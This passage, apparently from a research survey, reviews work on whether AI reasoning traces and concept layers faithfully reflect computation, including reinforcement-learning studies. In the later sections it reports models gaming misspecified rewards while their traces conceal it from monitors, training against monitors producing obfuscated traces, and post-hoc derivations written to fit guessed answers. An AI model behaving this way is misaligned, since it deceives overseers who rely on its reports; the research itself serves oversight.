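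The labeling method for this version may itself encourage leakage. Each concept belongs to one class, so "amazing flavors" would belong to the positive reviews. If a review is negative, the method sets its target score for every positive concept to zero, even if the reviewer praised the food. This correction raised accuracy by an average of 3.5%, but it builds part of the answer into the concept by training the variable for "amazing flavors" to mean something closer to "amazing flavors in a review that is positive overall".

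### Right answers from the wrong concepts

Besides leaking extra information into a concept, a system can learn a different concept from the one intended and still obey every rule it was given. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, study this in neuro-symbolic systems, where a neural network recognises concepts and a logical program computes the answer from them. They call it a reasoning shortcut. A system with a reasoning shortcut still uses the concepts to reach its answer, unlike one that goes straight from question to answer.

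Suppose a network reads two handwritten digits and a program adds them. Nobody tells the network which digit is which. It learns only from correct sums, and the training data contains just two kinds of example, 3 + 5 = 8 and 2 + 5 = 7. Several ways of reading the digits fit this data perfectly:

| | Reads "2" as | Reads "3" as | Reads "5" as | 3 + 5 | 2 + 5 | 5 + 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
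| Intended | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| Shortcut A | 3 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Shortcut B | 1 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 12 |

The network could assign any value from 0 to 7 to the "5", which gives eight such readings. The program adds correctly in every case, so its steps faithfully record how the system got its answer. The mistake shows only when someone looks at the concepts or tries a new sum such as 5 + 5.

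*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato and Teso, 2023) connects these shortcuts to the training objective, under which a wrong reading can score as well as the intended one. It also discusses the limits of two remedies, which the digits illustrate. The first is to require that the system can redraw the image from its concepts. This excludes shortcut A, which gives "3" and "5" the same value, but not B or the five other shortcuts, which all keep the digits distinct. The second is to label some concepts directly. In the digit example, labelling the fives is enough, because the sums then determine the other two digits.

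Labels help less when the answer gives less information about the concepts. If the program outputs only whether the sum is odd or even, the network could read each digit as any of the five digits with the same parity. It could also read every odd digit as even and every even digit as odd. In both cases the answer would still be right. Even if the training data included every possible pair of digits, about 19.5 million readings of the ten digits would fit the data. Labelling all the fives would still leave nearly 2 million.

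The essay grader could have the same problem. Its second and third rubric items are both worth 2 points. If a developer trained the grader only on final grades, it could swap the two items and still give every essay the right grade. Flipping either mark would change the grade by the expected 2 points, so that test would not reveal the swap. But the grader would tell a student who had left out the thesis statement that something else was missing.

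Marconato and colleagues conclude that reasoning shortcuts are hard to deal with and cast doubt on how trustworthy existing neuro-symbolic systems are. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), a later introduction to the subject, reviews more than ten possible remedies and includes an impossibility result on bounding the risk. It also extends the analysis to concept-based models in general.

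Like concepts, steps can be mislabelled. Neural module networks answer a question by assembling small networks with names such as "find", "filter" and "count". To count the black dogs in a picture, the system would find the dogs, filter out those that aren't black and count the rest. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues checked the modules' intermediate outputs in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (2020), using questions about pairs of photographs and about paragraphs of text. These outputs often differed from what the modules' names implied, even though the systems answered well. Training had rewarded correct final answers without requiring "find" to find the dogs.

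Subramanian and colleagues then trained the modules on correct intermediate outputs as well as final answers, and changed the design of some modules. The modules' behavior matched their names much more closely, with little loss of accuracy. This is encouraging for structured formats, but the training requires someone to supply the correct output of each step.

### What people made of Steerling's labels

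Madsen and colleagues tested with people whether the labels that Atlas wrote for Steerling's concepts describe anything recognisable. For each of 100 concepts, they collected the words that were unusually common in passages tagged with that concept, using the ratio

lift = P(word | concept) / P(word)

A word that is 20 times as common in those passages as in the whole collection has a lift of 20.

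Nine people saw only these word lists. They named each list they were given and rated how clearly its words formed a single concept, from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.52. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of responses, a borderline one in 27%, and an incoherent or noisy list in 17%. Agreement between raters was moderate, with an intraclass correlation of 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement.

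Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from.

| Source of the name | Average fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another person | 3.50 |
| A concept with a similar label | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in the library's subject hierarchy | 2.08 |

Atlas's names beat human-written ones in 62% of paired comparisons. So the labels are at least as good as those people write from the same words. This may be a modest standard, since people had only a list of words and may have lacked the expertise some topics needed. Madsen and colleagues note that the study supports the labelling method but doesn't verify every concept.

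A more important limit is that the word lists came from tagged passages of text, not from Steerling's activations. The study shows that "sports" is a good name for a group of passages, but it can't show that the model's "sports" variable responds only to sports.

Another measure is based on the model's internals. A judge model rated how well each concept's label matched the tokens that the concept makes most likely, and Steerling averaged 3.77 out of 5. This is useful evidence because training didn't directly reward such a match. However, the score only covers a concept's effect on the output. A concept that makes the right words more likely could still become active for reasons unrelated to its label.

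To reduce leakage, Madsen and colleagues train the output layer on the Atlas labels in place of the model's own activations, so that it doesn't learn to rely on extra information in the activations. They do this constantly at first and less often later (half the time in their smaller models), which leaves some room for leakage. They also penalise correlation between the named and unnamed concepts, but uncorrelated variables can still be closely related. For example, a number that is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 has no correlation with its square, although it determines the square. Mahinpei and colleagues found that concepts still leaked into one another after a method called concept whitening had removed all correlation between them.

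### Could the concepts be only for show?

After Guide Labs released Steerling, a writer on the forum LessWrong objected to training its concept scores to match labels, comparing this to "the most forbidden technique", a nickname for training a model on the same signals that people use to monitor it. The model might then look interpretable even though the concepts it displays have no causal effect on its decisions. CB-LLM shows that this worry is realistic, since its DBpedia concepts were 99% accurate even when they had little control over the text.

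In Steerling, the concepts lie on a linear path to the output, and each one adds a known amount to the score of every token. If a stated concept had almost no effect on the output, the list of contributions would show amounts close to zero for it.

The residual makes this reply weaker than it looks. Suppose the publishing concept contributes 2 of the 10 points in the score for "journal". If someone sets the concept to zero and leaves the residual as it was, the score falls to 8. But if the model recalculated the residual after the edit, the residual's contribution would rise by 2 and the score would stay at 10. In ordinary use, the output is therefore the same whatever values the concepts take, and the contributions divide up a score that the hidden state has already fixed.

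Training removed parts of the residual at random, which gives the concepts a real role. This seems to have worked fairly well, since the residual's share averaged only about 12% after the second stage of training, although the other 88% or so includes unnamed concepts. The best evidence that named concepts matter comes from steering, where adding a concept changes what the model writes.

None of this shows whether the "sports" variable also encodes gender, because a mislabelled variable can still have a large effect. To test the label, researchers could compare the variable's activation on pairs of passages about the same match, one about a women's team and one about a men's team. If the activation differed consistently, the variable would be encoding more than sports.

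## Can readable parts and written reasoning be joined in one model?

A model with a concept layer can show how much a concept such as "income" contributed to an output, and the same model can write out its reasoning. The written reasoning may not match the variables in the concept layer, because neither design requires it to. A developer could link the two by having software generate the explanation from the variables, checking the model's written reasoning against them, or training the model to describe them.

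Generating the explanation from the computation itself leaves the least room for a mismatch between them. Moxia's software generates explanations from the record of its solver's steps. A template could similarly turn a concept layer's contributions into sentences, so that the text could mention only what the layer contains. But such an explanation comes after the computation, so the model can't use it to work anything out. A developer who wants the model to reason in words has to keep the written trace and find a way to test whether it matches the computation.

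### Checking a loan decision

Suppose a bank's model approves loans that score above 2.2. For one applicant, a concept layer splits a score of 3.9 into 2.0 from income, 1.5 from repayment history and 0.4 from the residual. The model writes in its trace that it approved the loan because of repayment history. Software can test this explanation by removing parts of the score and adding up the rest.

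| Removed | Remaining score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.9 | Approved |
| Repayment history | 2.4 | Approved |
| Income | 1.9 | Refused |
| Repayment history and residual | 2.0 | Refused |

The trace is technically true, since repayment history did add 1.5 points. But the concept layer shows that the model would have approved the loan without repayment history and refused it without income, which the trace omits.

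The last row complicates this result. Income alone gives 2.0 points, which isn't enough, so the applicant could do without a good repayment history only because of 0.4 points that no named concept explains.

Barez and colleagues expect this sort of benefit from readable architectures. They write that such a model "does not guarantee faithful reasoning", but that its transparent computations let people identify spurious steps and see how they arose. In the loan example, the model still wrote a misleading trace, but the layer gave the bank something to compare it with.

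That comparison can also miss the real cause. Suppose the application doesn't state an income, and the network infers one from the applicant's postcode. The layer still shows 2.0 points for income, and a better trace would name income as the main reason. The layer and the trace would then agree, but neither would show the postcode's influence. The bank could detect this leakage only by changing the postcode and rerunning the model with the rest of the application unchanged. If the contribution from income fell from 2.0 to 0.2, the total would be 2.1, and the model would refuse the same applicant because of the new postcode.

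### Comparing words with hidden states

An ordinary network has no labelled variables, so researchers have to identify some before they can compare them with a trace. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (Li, Damianou and Rosser, 2025) describes a method called Concept Walk, which uses contrasting examples to find a direction in the hidden states that represents a concept, then measures where each written step falls along it. The researchers tested it on Qwen3-4B with the concept of safety. When they altered the reasoning in easy cases, the effect on the hidden states soon faded, which they took as a sign that the reasoning was decorative. In hard cases the effect lasted. This fits the argument that models depend on their traces mainly for hard problems, but the test covered only one concept in one small model.

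A 2026 method called GeoFaith turns internal signals into a training reward. Lv, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Faithful Reasoning Processes with Spatio-Temporal Latent Dynamics for Large Language Models*, stop the trace after each chunk of reasoning, insert the model's final answer and measure how uncertain the model is about it at that point. They then look for three patterns in a sliding window of these entropy values:

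penalty = 0.5 × flat + 0.3 × spike + 0.2 × oscillation

"Flat" is 1 if the average change is below 0.1, and "spike" is 1 if the latest change is larger than 1. "Oscillation" is the share of consecutive pairs of changes that go in opposite directions. If the uncertainty falls steadily from 1.2 to 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the penalty is zero. If it stays at 0.1, the penalty is 0.5.

A separate network, trained on hidden states from other traces, provides a second signal by estimating whether the final hidden state lies in a region that those traces cover well. The reward is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and the two internal signals adjust it.

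GeoFaith raised Qwen3-4B's average accuracy across four benchmarks to 73.9%, from 69.6% when training scored only the answer. It also raised the share of steps rated faithful from 76.9% to 82.6% and shortened the traces by more than a third. For Qwen3-1.7B, the share of faithful steps rose only from 54.7% to 57.0%.

However, the faithfulness ratings came from three language models that read the text. Lv and colleagues aim for "observable" faithfulness, in which the reasoning is valid, grounded in evidence and consistent with the answer. They distinguish this from causal faithfulness, in which the trace reflects the computation that caused the answer. Their internal score was much better at finding faulty reasoning in mathematics (AUROC 0.835 to 0.896 on one benchmark) than at finding unfaithful traces among the logic questions that Shen and colleagues labelled (0.537 to 0.602).

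The penalty for flat uncertainty might still discourage some unfaithful traces. If a model has computed its answer before it starts writing, its uncertainty should be low and flat from the start. But a model could learn to write a justification that makes the answer look gradually more certain, because the reward doesn't compare the meaning of each step with what the hidden states encode at that step.

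Both methods use ordinary transformers. Nobody seems to have checked a language model's written reasoning against a built-in concept layer at scale. Steerling-8B has such a layer, but Madsen and colleagues mainly evaluated its labels, steering and benchmark scores.

### Training a model to describe itself

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to answer questions about their internal states. They asked three kinds of question and took the correct answers from existing interpretability methods:

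- **Feature descriptions:** What kind of text activates a particular direction in the hidden states? For a direction that responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", the answer might be "city names". The answers for training came from Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of labelled features.
- **Activation patching:** What happens to the output when researchers replace part of the internal state? For example, they could run the model on "Paris is the capital of" but insert hidden states from "Rome is the capital of", then record whether the answer changes to Italy.
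- **Input ablation:** What happens when they remove part of the input? They added a hint such as "Hint: B" to multiple-choice questions and compared the model's answers with and without it.

The researchers left the original model unchanged and trained a copy of it, along with other models, to explain the original. If a model has privileged access to its own internals, its copy should explain the original better than the other models do.

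The table shows how well different explainers described Llama-3.1-8B. The first score is a judge model's rating, out of 100, of how closely each description matched the catalogue's label. The second is the correlation, multiplied by 100, between the activations a description predicts and the real ones. It was measured on whole hidden states, which didn't appear in training.

| Explainer | Match with label | Prediction for whole hidden states |
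|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (copy) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with aligned hidden states | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without this training, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The copy did better than Qwen and the much larger Llama model, but models closely related to the original did about as well as the copy. "Privileged access" may therefore be too strong a term. The explainer receives the direction as a vector, which a model with similar hidden states can interpret more easily. The larger Llama improved a great deal after the researchers trained a translation between its hidden states and the original's.

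The copy also needed little training data. With 0.8% of the features, it reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, while Qwen reached 24% to 66% of its own.

In the other two tasks, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to explain Qwen3-8B. For activation patching, the trained copy of Qwen gave exactly the right explanation in 64.0% of cases and Llama in 54.1%. For hints, the figures were 83.4% for Qwen and 58.1% for Llama. Without this training, Qwen scored 5.0% on activation patching and 8.9% on hints. It predicted a changed answer for only 8.6% of the hint questions, although the researchers had chosen them so that removing the hint changed the answer in about half.

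The hint task gives the clearest evidence that models have an advantage in explaining themselves, because the explainer sees only text and has no vectors to translate. But a copy of Qwen may do better than Llama simply because it can work out what it would answer without the hint, which is probably what the original would answer too. Llama's answer is more likely to differ, since Llama knows different things and makes different mistakes.

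An explainer trained on input ablation might reveal that the loan decision would change without the postcode. The bank could find this out more reliably by deleting the postcode and running the model again. A trained explainer is most useful when there are too many possible influences to test one by one.

Li and colleagues' results don't yet extend to reasoning traces. In the hint task, the model being explained answered in a single token, without reasoning first. The explanations also inherit any errors in the methods that supplied the training answers. The copy's feature descriptions scored slightly higher than the catalogue's labels on a standard automatic measure (45.1 against 43.3), which suggests the labels are noisy. Li and colleagues warn that people should check such self-descriptions with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high. They also suggest reversing the training, so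 that a model's behaviour changes to match its explanation. In the loan example, a model that says it decides by repayment history would be trained to do so.

### Explanations made of statements

The Scientist AI, a design by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, would use explicit statements to make predictions. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) present it as a safer alternative to AI agents that pursue goals. One of their concerns is that a model trained on human text learns what people would say, which may differ from what is true. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe the design in more technical detail.

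In the design LawZero is developing, a component called the Predictor takes a statement in ordinary language and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* compares the Predictor to a network of theories that people can query. A second component, the Explainer, proposes other statements that could help to answer the question, and the Predictor estimates their probabilities too. LawZero describes the pair in *The Scientist AI* as "a generator held accountable by a neutral estimator".

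Before training, software would separate facts from claims. If an applicant writes on a loan form that their income is £60,000, the data would record that they wrote this, without treating it as true. The Explainer would have to include "the applicant's income is £60,000" among its statements, so that the Predictor must judge whether the claim is true as well as whether someone made it.

Let A be the statement that the applicant will repay the loan, Q the information on the form, and T the statement that the applicant can afford the payments. The system can estimate A through T:

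P(A | Q) = P(T | Q) · P(A | T, Q) + P(not T | Q) · P(A | not T, Q)

Suppose the probability that the applicant can afford the payments is 0.8. If the probability of repayment is 0.9 when they can afford them and 0.4 when they can't, the overall probability of repayment is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. With more statements, the system would sample combinations of true and false and average the results. It could then show the user the statements along with the answer.

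The Predictor can also estimate A in a single step. Training penalises inconsistent probabilities, so this estimate should also end up close to 0.80. Bengio and colleagues argue that this penalty discourages misleading explanations, because a rationale that doesn't support its conclusion would violate the consistency rules.

This links the statements to the answer more strongly than an ordinary chain of thought does, since the system calculates its answer from the statements' probabilities. But Q still appears in every term on the right, so the form can affect the answer without going through T. A consistent statement can also be irrelevant. If the applicant would repay with a probability of 0.8 whether or not they could afford the payments, the result would still be 0.80. A reader would have to see all the probabilities, not just the sentence, to notice that T made no difference.

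The probabilities come from a neural network. If the applicant's postcode raised the network's probability that they could afford the payments, the explanation would show this only if the Explainer proposed a statement about the postcode. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network could hold beliefs that never appear in its statements. They expect hidden meanings to be rare, because a statement has to fit many paraphrases, measurements and other claims in the data, and a hidden meaning would fit them less well. The argument is reasonable but needs testing. Their main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, and doesn't guarantee faithful explanations.

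Bengio and colleagues list requirements for separating facts from claims but don't give a finished algorithm, and they leave much of the empirical testing to future work. LawZero doesn't appear to have published a trained Scientist AI.

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven current models and found that they already have some of the consistency that the design calls for. Each model received a set of records, such as a news source's past accuracy, and estimated the probability of a claim. In separate conversations, it estimated the probability that the source was careful, the probability of the claim if the source was careful, and the probability of the claim if the source was careless. Potash used the formula above to combine these estimates and compared the result with the model's direct answer.

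The average difference was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Other models were less consistent, especially when a claim had several linked parts and the evidence was in words instead of numbers. Asking the same questions in three wordings showed that some of the inconsistency was random. But for four models, including GPT-6.1 Sol to a small degree, part of it remained across all three wordings. Models that reasoned longer weren't more consistent. The two most consistent models used 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while three less consistent ones used 4,400 to 7,200.

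Larger differences between the two estimates came with larger errors in every model, so this check can flag unreliable answers even when nobody knows the truth. But it doesn't show which estimate to trust. When the two clearly disagreed, the estimate that went through explicit statements was usually closer to the truth for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but had the larger average error for Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

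However, agreement between the two estimates isn't evidence of faithfulness. A model that is good at probability will get the same result both ways, even if it never uses the source's carefulness when it answers directly.

### Concepts are not reasons

A reason is a proposition, which can be true or false, while most concepts in a layer like Steerling's are topics. "A high income makes up for a poor repayment history" and "a good repayment history makes up for a low income" would activate mostly the same concepts, although they are opposite reasons for approving a loan. Giving each proposition its own variable isn't practical. With Steerling's 33,732 concepts, statements of the form "X matters more than Y" alone would require more than 1.1 billion variables.

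The scores also cover shorter stretches of text than the reasons. Barez and colleagues point out that most current methods analyse a network's activity one token at a time, while a step of reasoning usually spans many words. Averaging the scores over a sentence would lose much of the sentence's meaning. "The applicant has missed a payment" and "the applicant has not missed a payment" differ by one word, so their averages could be very similar.

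A written argument also presents one step after another, while a network may run several computations at once, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it added 36 and 59.

Such parallel routes make edits harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues describe a test in which researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from an explanation of why √144 is 12, and the model still answered 12. The step may have been irrelevant, or another route may have produced the answer once the step was gone. Another route can't compensate in the last step of a concept layer, where removing a contribution always lowers the score by that amount, but it can in the layers below and from one token of a trace to the next.

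### From one token to a whole argument

Suppose the loan model writes 300 tokens of reasoning and ends with "approved". The concept layer can split the score for that last token exactly among its concepts. It might show that "creditworthiness" contributed most, because the model has just written that the applicant is creditworthy. Finding out why it wrote that would require examining the earlier tokens, each of which has its own exact split and also depends on the text before it.

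Even exact splits for all 300 tokens wouldn't explain the decision, because they leave out how the network's layers turned the earlier text into the active concepts. The splits therefore don't show how earlier tokens influenced later ones.

Small errors can also grow along the chain. When two tokens have almost equal scores, an explanation that predicts the effect of an edit to within 0.01 points can still be wrong about which token the model will write. If one of those tokens is "not", the rest of the argument may go in a different direction.

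Guarantees of different kinds don't combine easily either. One test might establish that the model writes "income" whenever its income variable is active, and another that this variable determines the decision. Even if both results are correct, the applicant's income may not have determined the decision, because the variable could be responding to postcodes. A guarantee for the whole system would also have to cover how the model computes the variable from the application.

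Bengio and colleagues face a similar problem with safety. Their system would withhold any answer that raises the log-odds of harm by a set amount or more, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). They acknowledge that many acceptable answers could still add up to an unacceptable risk. If the limit is 0.1 and the effects add, a hundred answers just below the limit could raise the log-odds by almost 10, which would turn a risk of one in a million into one of about 2%. They say developers must separately establish how the effects of single answers combine, and mention a risk budget for the whole series of answers as one option. No comparable rule exists for adding up the unfaithfulness of single steps.

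Even a complete account might be too long to use. Steerling allows up to 32 named concepts at each position, so a trace of 300 tokens could involve 9,600 named contributions. Reading them at one second each would take 2 hours and 40 minutes, not counting the unnamed concepts or the connections between tokens.

A faithful explanation can be incomplete. Barez and colleagues accept an idealised account that leaves out many internal computations, as long as it identifies the causally important factors and how they relate. But it is hard to know what is safe to omit. In the loan example, a summary of all contributions above 0.5 would leave out the residual, even though it decides the outcome once repayment history is removed.

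To reduce the effort of checking traces, Barez and colleagues suggest training a separate model to recognise reasoning that didn't cause the answer. It would learn from pairs of traces for the same question, one that led to the answer and one that only looks plausible. Researchers would still need internal checks to build those pairs, and Barez and colleagues consider it an open question whether the separate model would learn anything meaningful.

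## Does training preserve or erode faithfulness?

After pretraining, most reasoning models go through reinforcement learning, which usually rewards right answers. Any link a developer has built between the reasoning trace and the answer has to survive this stage.

### What a reward for right answers leaves open

As when Senatorov and colleagues trained models to write graphs, the software usually compares several responses to the same question. It calculates each response's advantage:

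advantage = reward − average reward of the group

If the advantage is positive, the update makes every token of a response more likely, and if the advantage is negative, less likely. Suppose a model writes four responses when asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm.

| How the model got its answer | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated it in the trace | 30 | 1 | +0.5 |
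| Recalled it, then wrote a derivation to match | 30 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Calculated it in the trace, with a slip in the last addition | 29 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Guessed, then wrote a derivation to match | 34 | 0 | −0.5 |

The first two responses get the same reward, although only the first trace is faithful. The third is faithful and mostly sound, but the update discourages it as strongly as the guess. If a question is too hard to answer without written steps, rewarding correct answers favours traces whose steps help produce the answer, since other traces rarely end in the right one. On easier questions, the reward favours neither kind of trace.

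Rewarding a model only for its answers can even make its traces worse. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark that checks each step of a trace against the text the model was given, reports that training Qwen3-1.7B this way raised its task score but lowered its average step score from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a reward for well-supported steps improved both scores.

### When the reward and the question disagree

Software that checks answers often rewards something slightly different from what the question asks for. To study how this affects traces, Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three models on deliberately wrong rewards. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but answers were rewarded for exceeding it. In another, the model compared two responses that people had liked equally, and earned more for preferring the one by Google's Gemini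 to the one by Claude. In the third, the model was asked for a correct program but was rewarded only if the program passed some tests and failed others. They also trained control versions on the right rewards.

By the end of training, the models with wrong rewards showed the unwanted behavior in 87% of their responses on average, compared with 5% for the controls. A second language model that monitored the traces flagged only 18% of these cases. In the word-limit task, the traces mostly contained plans for staying within the limit, but the answers were sometimes three times as long as allowed.

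The reward never depended on the content of the reasoning traces. Yan and Hewitt suggest that the models reasoned mainly about what the prompt asked, even as training changed their behavior. The control models make this interpretation convincing, although a reward that directly contradicts the instructions is cruder than most real mistakes in reward design.

Their remedy uses this habit. A language model looks at responses that earned different rewards and describes what seems to earn more. The researchers keep the description that helps an untrained model earn more reward, then add it to the prompt during training. The model being trained then discusses the real target in its traces, and monitorability, meaning how reliably a monitor can detect the behaviour from the trace, rises by 24 or 42 points depending on the measure. Developers don't need to know about the flaw in advance, but if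 the description is accurate, they could also use it to fix the reward.

### Rewarding the trace itself

Developers could also reward traces that look good to a monitor. The total reward is then

reward = r(A) + s(T)

where r scores the answer and s scores the trace. If a model earns a high r by cheating and a high s by appearing honest, the best total goes to a response that cheats and has an innocent trace. According to Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that training against a monitor can encourage models to conceal that they are exploiting their rewards.

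Not every reward on the trace creates this incentive. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) classify rewards on the trace as aligned with the reward on the answer, independent of it, or in conflict with it. Suppose the essay grader earns r when its grade matches a teacher's. A reward for marking the rubric items correctly would be aligned, because correct marks help it match the teacher's grade. A reward for British spelling in the trace would be independent. If the teacher favours long essays and s penalises any mention of length, the two rewards conflict, and the grader earns most by using length without mentioning it.

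Yan and Hewitt cite Kaufmann and colleagues' finding that traces can become obfuscated when the two rewards conflict. Yan and Hewitt's own results show that removing s isn't enough to keep traces informative, since a badly chosen r can by itself separate the trace from the behaviour.

### Improvements nobody trained for

Monitorability can also improve when the reward covers only accuracy and format. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with this kind of reward and ran hint tests during training. Their score is the share of hint-driven answers that a monitor flagged, multiplied by the share of other answers that it did not flag. A monitor that flags 80% of hint-driven answers and leaves 90% of the others unflagged scores 0.72.

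The table shows how much the score rose, averaged over the two models and several kinds of test.

| Training data | Gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The contrast between early and late training is probably exaggerated. The first column compares the best early score with the starting score, so lucky fluctuations inflate it. The second column starts from that inflated best score.

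The choice of data mattered. Instruction-following tasks, which require the model to obey explicit constraints, helped even when added after training on the other data, raising Qwen3-4B's peak score from 0.54 to 0.64. The DeepSeek model's average score was 0.39 after training on easy mathematics problems and 0.21 after training on hard ones. Allowing longer responses during training also lowered its average score. Monitorability didn't reliably improve as ability did.

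When monitorability scores were higher, models attended more to the prompt and less to the reasoning trace while generating their answers. The hints were in the prompt, so a model that attends to it more closely may mention them more often without relying more on its reasoning. Xiong and colleagues warn that this could create a false sense of monitorability. To check whether answers depended on the traces, they changed the conclusions at the end of traces. Versions of Qwen3-4B with higher monitorability also tended to follow these edits, but the link was less consistent for the DeepSeek model. However, a model that only copies the last line of its trace would also pass this check.

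The models were also less monitorable on harder test questions. A hint lets a model skip the reasoning, and it is most useful when the model can't solve the problem. The argument that hard problems force a model to reason in its trace therefore applies only when there is no such shortcut.

### Rewarding traces that predict behaviour

Jia and colleagues changed the training update but not the rewards. Somov and colleagues trained models on pairs of responses to edited structures. Other researchers reward faithfulness more directly.

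Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a trace if it helps another model predict how the first would answer an altered question. In the main version, the alteration removes a cue such as a professor's opinion:

1. The model answers a two-option question with the cue and again without it.
2. A second model, the simulator, reads the question with the cue, along with the trace and answer. It then predicts the answer without the cue.
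3. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its trace to state the cue's influence. It gets up to ten attempts to make the simulator's prediction correct.
4. Training makes traces that led to correct predictions more likely and the others less likely.

The model can still follow cues after training. In one example, gpt-oss-120b had to judge whether it was unacceptable to eat a husband's last donut, and the user thought it was acceptable. Before training, the model argued that the offence was minor. Afterwards, it reasoned that the act was unacceptable, then wrote that it would change its answer to match the user's view.

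A monitor's detection of cue-driven answers rose from 12% to 87% on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, with false alarms below 3%. The improvement carried over to six kinds of cue absent from training and to other subjects. After gpt-oss-20b trained on general exam questions, its monitoring score rose by 28 to 47 points on three new question sets. Task accuracy usually fell by only 1 or 2 points.

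Training helped much less with cues against an option than with cues in favour of one. For Qwen3-235B, the monitoring score rose from 34% to 72% on cues in favour, but only from 53% to 57% on cues against. Hase and Potts also tried more general alterations to the questions, such as asking for the least of something instead of the most. Predictions improved by about 2 points, and on two of four question sets this was because the answers had become more predictable. They saw no transfer between training on cues and training on general alterations. The models seem to have learned to report the influence of cues in favour of an option, which is useful, but not to describe their reasoning in general.

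Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, turned an existing faithfulness metric into a reward. They add a word or a user's opinion to a question. The metric is the correlation, across a dataset, between whether the addition changes the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. Each explanation gets a reward of 1 if it mentions an addition that changed the answer or omits one that didn't, and 0 otherwise.

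Suppose 100 additions change a model's answer and 100 don't. If the model mentions 80 of the first group and 20 of the second, it scores 0.6. A model that mentions all of the additions or none of them scores 0.

After training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.536 on added words and Qwen3-8B scored 0.404. On user opinions, their reported scores were 0.664 and 0.607, with up to 0.691 on question sets not used in training. These three user-opinion scores need checking because the paper gives the same figures for a separate experiment in which models only predicted whether an addition had mattered. Transfer between the two kinds of addition was weak. Llama trained on added words scored 0.178 on user opinions, but training on user opinions did not transfer to added words, and Qwen showed no such transfer.

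The model writes these explanations after it has answered, so they can't have produced the answer. The labels for I also come from the model as it was before training. If training changes what influences the model, the model may be rewarded for reporting an influence that no longer affects it. Cheah and colleagues acknowledge this and propose recalculating the labels as training proceeds.

### Rewarding supported steps

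*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewards individual steps. Its questions require facts from several documents, and a verifier checks whether each step uses only the necessary evidence. The update strengthens only the supported steps when a response has a positive advantage, and weakens only the unsupported steps when the advantage is negative. In the triangle example, it would not weaken the sound steps before the slip.

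The reward for the answer also discourages guessing. If the model starts with a share x₀ of right answers and y₀ of wrong ones, a right answer scores y₀, a wrong one scores −x₀, and declining to answer an answerable question scores 0. Qwen2.5-7B started with x₀ at about 0.59 and y₀ at about 0.16 on the training benchmark, so guessing on an answerable question scores higher on average than declining only if the chance of being right is above 0.59 / (0.59 + 0.16), or about 79%.

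During training, the share of supported steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5%, while rewarding only answers brought no meaningful improvement. Across three benchmarks, the model gave about as many right answers as one trained only on answers (82.4% against 82.8%) and about half as many wrong ones (7.3% against 14.4%).

The gains also carried over to mathematics, which wasn't part of the training. Accuracy on GSM8K was 14.6 points higher than with answer rewards alone, and the share of faithful steps on two mathematics benchmarks rose by 6.5 points. A language model judged those steps against reference solutions, so it may have marked down valid alternative methods.

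"Faithful" here means only that the evidence supports a step, so a model could still choose an answer first and then cite the right documents for it.

### Optimising a measure until it fails

A reward could target the causal link directly by paying the model more when its answer depends on its trace. *Why2Speak* describes an attempt with an assistant that decides whether to speak up in a group conversation. A wrong decision earned nothing, and a right one earned

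reward = 1 + 0.3d

where d was 1 if cutting the reasoning short changed the decision, and 0 if it didn't. After training, the decisions depended on the reasoning no more than before.

The likely reason is that d measures the wrong thing. Replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed even more decisions than cutting it, so much of the effect came from disrupting the usual format. A model could earn the bonus if its decisions depended on having some text in that place, regardless of the content. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one when people optimise it.

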